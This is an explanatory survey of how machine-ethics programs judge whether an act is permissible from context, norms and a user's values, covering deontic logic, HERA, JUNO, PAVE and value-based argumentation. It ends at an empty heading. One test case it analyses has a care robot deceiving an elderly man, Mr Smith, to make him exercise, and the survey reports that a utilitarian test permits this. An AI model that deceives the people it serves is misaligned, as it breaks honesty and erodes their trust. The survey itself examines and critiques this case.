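# How computational models judge whether an act is morally permissible from its context and a user's values

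## What does it mean for a program to judge an act permissible?

Computational models of moral permissibility are programs that take a description of a situation, often with an account of what some person values, and judge whether an act is permissible or whether someone may break a rule. Most of the work belongs to machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines some capacity for moral judgement. Some belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, where many software agents share an environment and need common rules. Researchers have designed such programs for phones that must either ring or stay silent, smart homes, self-driving cars and simulated towns with software pedestrians. Some programs consist of explicit logical rules, and others run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in response. With both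 kinds, the difficulty is that a rule that works in ordinary cases gives the wrong answer in unusual ones, and nobody can list all the unusual cases in advance.

### Permissible, forbidden, required

The basic vocabulary comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds (it is obligatory that *p* not happen) and permissible when O¬*p* does not hold. Every act is then exactly one of required, forbidden or optional (neither required nor forbidden), and the permissible acts are the required and the optional ones. Someone who calls an act permissible is therefore saying little in its favour, only that it is not forbidden.

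The scheme works only if obligations never conflict, so that O*p* and O¬*p* never hold together. But everyday rules often conflict. Someone who has promised to be home by six and passes an accident on the way has a reason to stop and a reason to drive on. To give a useful verdict, a program therefore has to weigh the competing reasons, and "permissible" means not forbidden, all things considered.

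A permissible act also need not be the best one available. A colleague can sensibly tell you that you may skip the meeting but ought to attend, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar remark to show that permission pairs with "must" and not with "ought". Permissible acts include those that go beyond the call of duty. Writers on machine ethics do not always distinguish permissible acts from the best ones. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes rule-based design as a search for rules that pick out the morally correct act, or at least a permissible one. A program that approves only the top-ranked act will reject many permissible acts.

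### No vehicles in the park

It helps to separate three questions: whether a rule applies to an act, whether breaking that rule is justified, and which of the available acts is best. The standard example for distinguishing them is a sign at a park gate that reads "No vehicles in the park."

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced the rule in 1958 to argue that rules have a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a military truck in working order that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without first asking what the rule is for. If he was right, a program could not settle whether a rule applies before considering whether applying it makes sense, and the first two questions would become one. Schauer (2008),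 in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller's example counts against him. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, whereas a bed of poppies planted as a memorial would raise no question under the rule. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's cases, a rule against sleeping in a railway station, which a tired passenger breaks by nodding off while he waits for a late train. The rule clearly applies to him because he is asleep, even though throwing him out would be silly.

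Suppose a program enforces the park rule by checking whether the thing at the gate is a vehicle. An ambulance arrives for a man who has collapsed by the pond, and the program bars it because it is a vehicle. Then someone flies a drone over the playground. The program lets it through because a drone is not a vehicle on a plain reading, although it may threaten the safety and quiet that the rule was meant to protect. The two mistakes need different fixes. The rule applies to the ambulance, but the program has no way to recognise a good reason for breaking it. No listed rule applies to the drone, and the program has treated the lack of a prohibition as permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real bodies of rules have such gaps. For example, no authority may yet have decided whether a website may store people's search data. Adding "except ambulances" and "no drones" to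 the sign would fix these two cases but not similar ones, such as a fire engine or a model rocket.

Opinions differ on how to describe the ambulance once it is in the park. In a hypothetical from a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the park's owner asks the gatekeeper whether any vehicles came in that day. Saying no would be a lie, so an honest gatekeeper would say that one did, and that she thought an ambulance would be all right. Even so, the post holds that letting the ambulance in conflicts only with the owner's words and is consistent with the rule those words established.

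*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, turns a similar view into definitions a program can use. A norm is *activated* when its condition holds in the situation, and *defeated* when it is activated but an exception also holds. Doing what a defeated norm prohibits is non-compliance, but only non-compliance with an undefeated norm counts as a violation, so the ambulance driver violates nothing. Alcaraz also describes a rival reading, in which the norm stays in force and the driver breaks it. The term "justified violation", meaning an act that breaks a norm but is permissible because of the reasons for it, fits this second reading. The ambulance may enter under both readings, but the second keeps a record that a rule was broken, which is useful if the agent should afterwards explain itself or apologise.

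Context enters earlier still, when the program classifies the act. In Alcaraz's example of a "counts-as" norm, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person who takes it is the shop's manager. If the program misclassifies the act, the error carries into every later step.

### Input, combination, output

These programs look different but share a structure. Each takes features of the situation, one or more norms, and often a set of values, combines them by some method, and outputs a verdict.

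*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that walk and drive around a simulated town and must sometimes decide whether to break a traffic rule. The input records whether an authority figure is present and how far away, what nearby agents are doing, and a list of cues, each with a type, a distance and a severity from 1 to 100. Distance matters because a fire justifies driving the wrong way up a street if it is two tiles away but not if it is fifty tiles away. A language model converts the input into five scores: the risk of getting caught, how far others are complying, how far others would expect compliance, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of breaking it. The legitimacy score depends on whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the proposed breach is minimal, and whether any compliant act would have the same outcome.

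Each agent has a legitimacy threshold, which the language model sets once from a description of the agent's character, higher for cautious characters and lower for risk-takers. If the legitimacy score falls below the threshold, the prompt instructs the model to return "comply", however large the benefit and however small the risk. Above it, the model may return "violate". With either answer, it gives a written justification and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The test for alternatives shows that the answer to one of the three questions can affect another. An ambulance crew, for example, has a much weaker case for driving over the grass if it could reach the patient just as fast on foot.

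Every method of combination needs a way to decide whether enough of one good can justify breaking a rule, and a threshold of this kind is one way. AJAR, an earlier framework of Alcaraz and colleagues, converts moral judgements into numbers and combines them with the reward for doing the task, so one can be traded off against the other. Alcaraz now considers this acceptable for ethical values, where compromise is normal, but wrong for norms, because complying with a norm is an obligation and not one preference among others. The thesis builds on an alternative that estimates the reward and the violations each act will bring. It treats an act as permissible if its expected violations stay within a set limit, then picks the most rewarding of the permissible acts.

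Outputs vary too. Some programs return yes or no, some return blame, neutrality or support, and some return a graded score. Scores need care, since the same number can mean quite different things. In one version of AJAR, a judge collects the arguments for and against an act that survive each other's attacks and returns

score = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against),

or ½ if none survive. Two surviving arguments for and one against give ⅔. But ½ can mean that the case is evenly balanced, or that the judge found nothing relevant in it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model checks agents' recent actions against a list of norms and returns 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 when it is uncertain. That 0.5 expresses doubt about the facts or the norm, and does not describe an act that is half wrong. The prompt also tells the model to make no assumptions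 about the wider context. Such a checker addresses whether a rule was broken and leaves open whether breaking it was justified. An ambulance would score 1.

### Values, norms and the people affected

A value is a broad aim that a person cares about, such as privacy, security or kindness, and an act can promote or demote it. The idea comes from psychology. In the 1970s Milton Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of eighteen values, one of end states such as freedom or a world at peace, the other of ways of behaving such as honesty. Shalom Schwartz later proposed ten basic values arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Security, for instance, is opposite the wish for novelty and independence. Both thought that people differ less in which values they recognise than in how they order them. A program needs this ordering when an act promotes one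 value and demotes another. Such a ranking or weighting is called a value preference. It may change with context. For example, a person who guards her privacy at work may care little about it on a mountain in a storm.

Norms are more specific than values. A norm is a shared rule about what someone is committed to do, or prohibited from doing, under given conditions. For example, colleagues in a meeting have a commitment to one another to keep their phones quiet. Alcaraz writes F(stop | on_road) for a prohibition on stopping when the vehicle is on the road. A person either keeps a norm or breaks it, but an act can serve a value to different degrees. This is partly why designers look to values when they need grounds for an exception to a norm.

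Whether an act is permissible also depends on whose values count. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) has each software agent represent one primary user and treats other people affected by the agent's actions as stakeholders. Suppose a relative makes an urgent call to Alice during a meeting. Her phone's agent weighs three norms: ring for urgent calls, ring for family, and stay silent in meetings. If the first two together outweigh the third, the phone rings. Bob's agent has no access to these reasons, so it registers only a broken meeting norm and sanctions Alice. Even if Alice's agent shares its reasons, Charlie's agent may still object, because it does not accept the family norm and may give urgency less weight than quiet. A personal agent that decides whether to share its user's location faces the same kind of conflict.

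Designers also differ on where a program's moral content should come from. The usual classification, which *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) credits to Allen, Smit and Wallach in 2005, has three types. In top-down design, people write down a moral theory or a set of rules and the program applies it. In bottom-up design, the program learns from labelled examples or by trial and error. Hybrid design combines the two. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), top-down programs are generally easier to verify, because engineers can use long-established methods for checking symbolic reasoning, but they adapt poorly to cases that nobody foresaw. Learned programs cope better with messy situations, but it is hard to find out what they have learned. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) gives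 an example of hybrid design. Its designers crowd-sourced the list of features that people consider morally relevant, which made the program's theory less arbitrary than if they had picked the features themselves. None of these categories specifies whose morality the program follows, and the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) reports a proposal for a fourth category, personal values, to allow for agents that follow different ethical systems or rank the same principles differently.

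### Three standards of success

Saying that such a program works could mean at least three things. Its verdicts might match the judgements people make, for example about when it is all right to cut in line. They might reflect the particular user's values. Or they might be morally correct.

A program can meet one of these standards and fail another. If Alice puts family above everything, an agent that lets a relative's call ring during a funeral may be faithful to her values, though nearly everyone there will think it wrong. A program that always sides with the majority does well on agreement, but it fails users who belong to a minority and repeats any prejudices the majority has. A program that reaches the right answer when both its user and most people are wrong would score badly on agreement and on faithfulness to the user, the two standards that are easiest to measure.

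Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue against treating agreement with human judgements as the goal. People judge with limited time, attention and information, so a machine that imitates their judgements risks copying those limits. They propose to measure a reasoner against an ideal one that represents every affected party and follows the consequences of an act indefinitely. The ideal value of a course of action is Σ γᵗU(s(t)), where U(s(t)) is the total welfare in the situation at time *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later times. A real reasoner has to group parties together and stop looking after some number of steps, and its "moral regret" is the expected loss from those shortcuts. This standard is clear, but it requires someone to choose U, and they decline to argue for any particular moral values. It therefore measures how well a program pursues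 a given moral objective and does not settle the dispute over which objective is right.

To be faithful to a user, a program must first find out what the user values. It can ask through surveys, comparisons, ratings or dialogue, which is called elicitation. It can also estimate the user's values from behaviour, past choices or a few answers, without asking about the act at hand, which is called value inference. Alice's phone could ask her how much family calls matter during meetings, or it could notice that she has answered her mother's last five calls. Asking takes up her attention, and her general answer may not match what she wants on a particular day. Inference interrupts her less, but the program has to guess her reasons. She may have answered those five calls because she puts family first, but it could equally be because her mother was ill that month.

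## How can a program reach a verdict from explicit moral principles?

The most direct way to give a program a moral standard is to write it down. A designer states the facts, values and principles in a formal logic, and the program derives a verdict from them much as it would a theorem. Because the designer supplies the reasons, the program does not have to infer them.

### From beliefs to a verdict

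Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide an agent's judgment into four steps. The agent first assesses the situation to form beliefs (statements it stores as true) and desires (its goals). Next it works out which actions are feasible and which would satisfy a desire. It then applies a theory of the good, made up of values and moral rules. For example, a value might link giving money to a poor person with generosity, and a moral rule might rate killing a human as immoral. Finally, it applies a theory of the right, a ranked list of principles for reconciling what is moral, what the agent wants and what it can do.

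The last two steps are separate so that the program can represent an act that is bad but still acceptable. Cointe and colleagues mention a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad under the theory of the good, but some philosophers would accept this theft under a theory of the right.

The worked case adapts an objection that Benjamin Constant raised against Kant. A is hiding in B's house. C, who intends to kill A, asks B where A is and threatens to kill B as well if B does not cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants no trouble with C. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and tests each option against three principles.

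| Action | A rule or desire supports it | No rule forbids it | Passes double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | yes | no | no |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

B ranks double effect highest, which rules out lying. The other two options, answering truthfully and refusing to answer, tie, and B refuses because refusing also breaks no rule. Cointe and colleagues state the entries in the table without deriving them, and at least one is open to dispute. A truthful answer gets A killed, so whether it passes double effect depends on how much B's own safety counts.

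An agent can use the same process to judge someone else's act. In a small program about Robin Hood, Paul is the only poor person Robin knows of, and the program tells Robin to give him money. Little John gives money to Peter instead. The program judges Little John unethical when it uses Robin's beliefs, in which Peter is not poor. When Cointe and colleagues replaced Robin's beliefs with Little John's, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, the verdict changed to ethical. Robin can also judge Little John by Little John's own values, rules and principles, if he has access to them. These substitutions let a program distinguish a mistake about the facts from a difference in morals.

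However, the program counts an act as ethical only if it is among the top-ranked acts, which is a stricter test than permissibility. If Little John had waited, Robin would have judged him unethical too, although no rule forbids waiting.

### A useful lie

The principle of double effect concerns acts with both good and bad consequences. HERA, a software library for robots, spells out the principle's conditions so that a program can check them one at a time. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes each situation with a "causal agency model". The model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, with an equation for what causes each consequence. It also records what the agent intends and gives each action and consequence a utility, which is a whole number, positive for good and negative for bad. Each moral principle is a logical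 formula, and an action is permissible under that principle if the formula is true in the model.

HERA's version of double effect permits an act if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The direct consequences are good on balance.

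In one test case, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. In the model, the lie causes a false belief (utility −1), which causes motivation, then exercise, then good health (+5). Without the lie, Mr Smith stays unhealthy (−5).

HERA's utilitarian test permits an action if no alternative has a higher total. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and honesty scores −5, so the test permits the lie and forbids honesty. Double effect gives the opposite verdict on the lie. Lying counts as neutral in itself here, the robot intends only Mr Smith's health, and the balance is positive, so the lie meets every condition except the fourth. It fails that one because the robot uses a bad consequence, the false belief, as its means. Removing the false belief from the model also removes the motivation, the exercise and the health. Lindner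 and colleagues also consider a version that assigns the −1 to the lie itself, in which the lie fails the first condition.

The verdict depends heavily on how the designer defines a cause. HERA uses a "but-for" test, in which one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA's version of the double effect principle permits this because that person would have drowned anyway, so under the but-for test the throw does not cause the death, though most people would say it does. Lindner and colleagues knew of more elaborate definitions of causation but chose this simple one.

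Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translate the same doctrine into a richer logic with operators for knowledge, belief and intention, because ordinary logic handles mental states badly. For example, a guard may intend to stop the man at the door without intending to stop her brother, even if the man is her brother. They also require the net benefit to exceed some set amount γ, whereas HERA requires only that it exceed zero. If γ were 5, the care robot's lie would fail this condition as well. They state a further condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, but leave it for later work because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. They propose using the doctrine as a checking layer on top of an existing system, which could be a planner or a neural network as long as it provides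 the few quantities the check needs.

### The same principle with a different idea of the good

Even a fully specified principle needs an account of which consequences are good. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, make this account a replaceable part of the program, separate from the facts, the causal reasoning and the theory of the right. In their test case, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease. One of them, Gamma, cures 50 patients, but 30 of those recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

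| Per 100 patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Act utilitarianism, good = helpfulness | forbidden | forbidden | permissible |
| Act utilitarianism, good = right to life | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect, good = helpfulness | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Double effect, good = right to life | permissible | permissible | forbidden |

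When the good is defined as helpfulness, a cure counts for the treatment, a death counts against it, and an unchanged patient counts as zero. The totals are −5, 5 and 20, so act utilitarianism picks Gamma. When the good is defined as respect for the right to life, any patient outcome that does not violate that right counts as good, even if the treatment did not help. The totals become 60, 50 and 40, so act utilitarianism picks Alpha. Double effect rejects Gamma in both cases because the deaths are a means to the cures.

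The program also includes a Kantian rule, which forbids all three treatments. As written, it forbids any act that affects people in a way the agent was not aiming at. It would therefore forbid a treatment that killed nobody but left one patient uncured, which is surely not what Kant meant. A formula can thus differ greatly from the principle it is named after, and Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as only one of many possible translations.

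### Switching encodings when the context changes

HERA's utilities are fixed within a model, but the value of an outcome can change with context. For example, people want to see in the evening but do not need to at night. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents JUNO, a system built to handle such changes. In JUNO, a context is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard φ is a logical formula that is true when the context applies, and f is a function that updates the ethical encoding, which consists of the utilities, the goals and the record of who is affected and how.

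One example is a smart home that switches lights off to save energy. Having the lights off scores 1. Poor visibility scores −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night. In the evening, switching a light off scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night it scores 1, as it does during the day, when people can see without the lamp, so the light goes off at both times.

In each cycle, JUNO reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, returns to a default model and applies every update whose guard is true. HERA then works out which actions are permissible, and JUNO carries out one. Several contexts can hold at once, such as night and fire, so Dennis and colleagues require that contexts which can overlap never give different values to the same item. They leave open how to resolve a real conflict between contexts. Suppose light is worth nothing at night but a great deal in a medical emergency.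 The designer would have to rewrite the night context to exclude emergencies, much like adding "except ambulances" to the park sign, and then look for the next exception.

JUNO can replace its utilitarian test with a Kantian one from Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). Roughly, if an agent uses someone as a means to a goal, that person must also benefit from the goal. The test covers only people the agent knows about. Suppose noisy children would quieten down if the house switched on the games console. The utilitarian version switches it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version does so only for the presents, because the children benefit from those but not from the parent's programme. However, the Kantian test rules out actions but does not rank the rest. On a quiet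 evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, so Dennis and colleagues use the utilitarian scores to choose among the actions that pass.

To verify JUNO they used model checking, in which software explores every sequence of contexts that the agent could meet and looks for a violation of a stated property. They checked one:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

The property checked was that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. This held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. The check is useful when users edit the encoding themselves, for example because they have changed their minds about screen time. If an edit breaks the property, the checker returns a situation in which it fails.

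The proof starts from the agent's belief, so it doesn't show that the house keeps people safe. The property stays true even if the smoke detector is broken and the house burns down. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. The proof doesn't establish that the residents value safety at 50 and being able to see at 10, the figures in the default model. Checking this requires comparing the program with people. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one proposal, an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match those of an ethicist. The test doesn't settle which people to consult. Dennis and colleagues ask in their ethics statement who gets left out when designers gather stakeholders' values, and when society's values should override a user's.

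### When principles disagree

The care robot has one principle that permits its lie and another that forbids it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot could hesitate and ask a person what is right. Cointe and colleagues rank the principles in advance. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a third method, which judges each act in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against an act if it violates a moral theory that an outcome of the alternative does not. Ideally, the agent finds an act that no outcome counts against. Value-based argumentation instead compares the values behind the competing arguments.

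*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives each moral theory a weight, called a credence, that changes with the context. The credence can be the share of people who endorse the theory or one person's confidence in it. Szabo and Modgil argue that a theory's credence should fall in contexts where the theory works badly. A small robot with little time predicts consequences poorly, so it should rely less on utilitarianism. Rules work badly in situations their makers did not foresee, and Szabo and Modgil give the ambulance at the park gate as an example.

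Let c(t) be the initial credence in theory *t*, and let each contextual factor g(x,t) be a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well the theory applies to act *x*. The adjusted credence is

c_x(t) = α · g₁(x,t) · … · g_m(x,t) · c(t)

where α rescales the results so that the credences for each act add up to 1. An act's score is Σ c_x(t) · t(x), where t(x) is how highly theory *t* rates it, and the highest score wins. In a more cautious version, the smallest of the factors and the initial credence replaces their product.

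Szabo and Modgil give the everyday example of a conversation between Sally and PAL, an assistant that plans her holidays. Málaga has a smaller carbon footprint than Lanzarote, which they treat as a consequentialist reason to choose it. PAL reminds Sally that she has previously preferred places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. They call this reason deontological, which is an odd label for a preference about value. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time because the weather will be gorgeous and she will hardly be in the hotel.

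They give no figures for this case, so these are illustrative. Suppose Sally's initial credence is 0.4 for the carbon argument and 0.6 for the hotel argument, and each argument gives 1 to its favoured destination and 0 to the other. Lanzarote wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose her remark then reduces the hotel argument's factor to 0.25 and leaves the carbon argument's at 1. Multiplying each credence by its factor gives 0.4 and 0.15, which rescale to about 0.73 and 0.27, so Málaga wins. The cautious version gives about 0.62 and 0.38. Someone still has to decide that "I'll hardly be in the hotel" means a factor of 0.25.

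Szabo and Modgil's main formal result is a proof that a broad class of methods, including the scoring rule above with either way of adjusting credences, violates the weak Pareto principle. This principle requires the overall ranking to place one act above another whenever every theory prefers it. The violation occurs because each act gets its own set of credences. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. One theory rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other rates them 4 and 3, so both prefer the left. After adjustment for the robot's limited computing power, the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61,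 so the robot goes right even though both theories prefer the left.

Szabo and Modgil find this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. By their account, women had the higher admission rate in every department at Berkeley but the lower rate overall, because more of them applied to competitive departments. The comparison could equally count against their method, since the department figures are the better guide to how Berkeley treated women.

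The method's verdict can also depend on where a theory's rating scale starts. Both theories are unreliable about the left room, but because their factors are both 0.1, rescaling cancels the discounts and restores the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The right room wins because most of its weight moves to the theory that gives higher ratings. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's ratings leaves its preference exactly as strong, but the left room then wins by 1 to 0. With fixed credences, such a shift would never change the ranking. The method therefore needs a common zero point for different moral theories, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in this way, or that machines should.

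### Who supplies the model?

All these programs depend on what someone writes in advance. For the care robot, a designer had to state that the lie would lead to exercise and that a false belief has a value of −1. If that value were −11, lying would score −6 and honesty −5, so the utilitarian test would forbid the lie. Lindner and colleagues list the need to build causal models by hand as a limitation.

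One partial remedy is to give the robot several candidate models and a probability for each, which it updates when it sees people praise or condemn something. In a deliberately silly example, the robot does not know whether cakes or deaths are good. It starts with 50% confidence that the utilitarian test permits baking a cake rather than killing three people. Seeing someone praise a cake leaves this figure unchanged, because killing might still be better. The figure rises to 80% after the robot also sees someone condemn a death. In HERA, a person still has to write the candidate models and the causal links. Other programs learn from human judgements how much each consideration should count.

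Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also objects to hand-written moral rules. For instance, a rule against causing harm forbids a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. Olson replaces the list of rules with a procedure based on Kant's universal law. The program takes an act and its purpose, then works out what would happen if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. If the act would no longer achieve the purpose, it is impermissible. Suppose Karli wants to borrow travel money from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, Jan would not believe her, so the act is impermissible. The program needs fewer moral rules, but someone must still specify how people react to promises nobody keeps. For now, Olson also leaves the circumstances out of the description of the act, because an agent could tailor them to get the verdict it wanted. As a result,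 the program ignores some context that matters.

Language models may reduce the work of writing such programs. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about rules, describes systems in which a language model translates ordinary text into a symbolic program and a separate solver runs it. A person then has to check the translation, which may be quicker than writing the program by hand but requires the same understanding of the case.

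The designers mainly reply that people can inspect an explicit verdict and verify the program behind it. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) shows that a checker can give the reason for its verdict, for example that a plan is impermissible because lying is bad. HERA's robot can likewise explain that telling the lie would use a bad means. Dennis and colleagues add that clear encodings make it harder to deploy a deliberately unethical system, although they admit that the same technique could encode unethical behaviour.

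This helps much more when a premise is wrong than when one is missing. Mr Smith's daughter could look at the model, see that it assigns a penalty of only 1 to deceiving her father, and object. But if nobody wrote down that Mr Smith may stop trusting the robot once he learns about the junkyard, neither the explanation nor the proof will include that risk.

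## Can a user's ranking of values justify breaking a rule?

In value-based argumentation, a program searches for reasons to reject a verdict, which makes missing premises easier to find. It treats a proposal to act as an argument, tries a standard list of objections against it, and uses a ranking of values to decide which objections succeed. Bench-Capon designed the method in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* for disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong. He adopted the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances, so the same argument may convince one audience and not another.

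In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to rule-breaking. They imagine bollards at the entrance to the park. An engineer could prove that the bollards keep every vehicle out, but that includes ambulances, so they can harm the safety they were meant to protect. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore want agents to reason about the values behind a rule as well as the rule itself.

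### A reason to act, and seventeen ways to challenge it

The basic unit is an argument scheme, a template for a reason to act. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) uses a version with five slots: the present circumstances, an act, the new circumstances it leads to, the goal they achieve, and the value that goal promotes. In the ambulance case, the argument would be that a man has collapsed by the pond, so the ambulance should drive in. This would put a crew beside him so that he gets treatment in time, which promotes the safety of people in the park.

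This argument stands until someone challenges it successfully. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen "critical questions" that a challenger can ask, and sort them into three stages of reasoning. The table shows some of them, with examples from the park.

| Stage | Some of the questions | At the park gate |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the problem (8 questions) | Would the act have the stated result? Would the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? | Is the path wide enough for an ambulance? |
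| Establishing the facts (2 questions) | Are the circumstances as stated? Will other people play their part? | Has the man collapsed, or is he asleep? |
| Choosing the act (7 questions) | Is there another way to reach the goal? Does the act have a side effect that demotes a value? | Could the crew go in on foot? |

The question about side effects would at least have prompted the designer of Mr Smith's robot to consider his loss of trust.

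To generate such arguments automatically, a program needs a model of the situation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition depends on a joint action, which is what all the agents do at the same time, and τ(q, j) is the state that follows when joint action j takes place in state q. A second function, δ(q, q′, v), is +, − or = according to whether the move from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Each + gives the agent an argument for doing its part of the joint action, and each − gives an argument against. The seventeenth question, whether the other agents will do their parts, became necessary once the model included joint actions, because an agent controls only its own part.

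### How the ranking settles an attack

An objection is also an argument, with a value of its own behind it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, represent each audience by its ranking of values and state when an attack succeeds:

A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

In one example, Sarah cannot afford both a holiday and a new car, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. If she prefers the holiday, the attack fails and she keeps her old car. Jeremy loves cars, so for him the same attack succeeds and he gives up the holiday, though neither he nor Sarah has made a mistake in logic.

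The program deletes every attack that fails for the audience. It then accepts the arguments with no remaining attackers, along with any that those arguments defend. As long as no closed loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each ranking gives exactly one set of accepted arguments. Claims of fact have the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. Otherwise, a driver who ranked punctuality above truth could dismiss a report of an oncoming lorry.

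The program accepts some arguments however the user ranks the values, others only under particular rankings, and some under no ranking. Suppose argument A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A, where A and B are based on progress and C is based on safety. If the user ranks safety first, B's attack on C fails and C defeats A, so the program accepts B and C. If the user ranks progress first, C's attack on A fails and A defeats B, which was C's only attacker, so the program still accepts C.

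### Two drivers and one obstacle

Bench-Capon and Modgil analyse the British rule that drivers keep to the left. The rule serves safety and progress towards the driver's destination, yet people break it on most journeys to pass parked cars, roadworks and cyclists. In the main case, a stationary obstacle blocks one driver's lane while another car approaches in the other lane, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 possible joint actions.

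| What the first driver does | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | kept | Hits the obstacle, which demotes his own progress and safety |
| Stops | kept | Demotes his own progress |
| Changes lane, and the other car continues or slows | broken | Head-on collision, which demotes both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane, and the other car stops | broken | Demotes the other driver's progress |
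| Changes lane, and the other car changes lane too | broken | Demotes the other driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane, and the other car mounts the pavement | broken | May demote pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | broken | Puts pedestrians' safety at risk |

However the first driver keeps the rule, he loses something it was meant to protect, so he has a reason to consider breaking it. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe his choice in prose, but it is easy to express in the scheme as two arguments. The argument for changing lane is that the other car will stop and he will get past, which promotes progress. The argument for staying put is that the other car may keep going and hit him if he changes lane, which demotes safety. The two arguments attack each other because he cannot both change lane and stay put.

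A cautious driver ranks safety above progress. For her, the argument about a collision defeats the argument for changing lane, and not the reverse, so she stops. A driver in a hurry ranks progress above safety, so for him the argument for changing lane defeats the argument about a collision. His ranking justifies crossing the line and hers does not, although the road, the facts and the rule are the same. Bench-Capon and Modgil call a driver with his ranking reckless and expect most people to stop.

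A driver who decides to break the rule still has to choose how. Mounting the pavement would spare him from relying on the other driver, but it could injure any number of pedestrians. If he ranks his progress above the safety of motorists but below the safety of pedestrians, he can justify using the other lane but not the pavement. If no car is coming, changing lane demotes nothing, whereas stopping demotes progress and mounting the pavement carries some risk even on a street that looks empty. No ranking could favour either of those over changing lane, so the cautious driver should cross the line as well.

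The labels +, − and = do not record how much an act affects a value or how likely the effect is, so a delay of ten seconds and a delay of an hour both count as − for progress. A driver who applied "safety first" strictly to every risk, however small, would rarely drive at all. For the oncoming car, Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest either adding arguments about what its driver will probably do or calculating expected values. Calculating expected values requires numbers that a plain ranking does not include, and they consider a full calculation of utilities impractical for moral decisions in general.

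### Getting away with it

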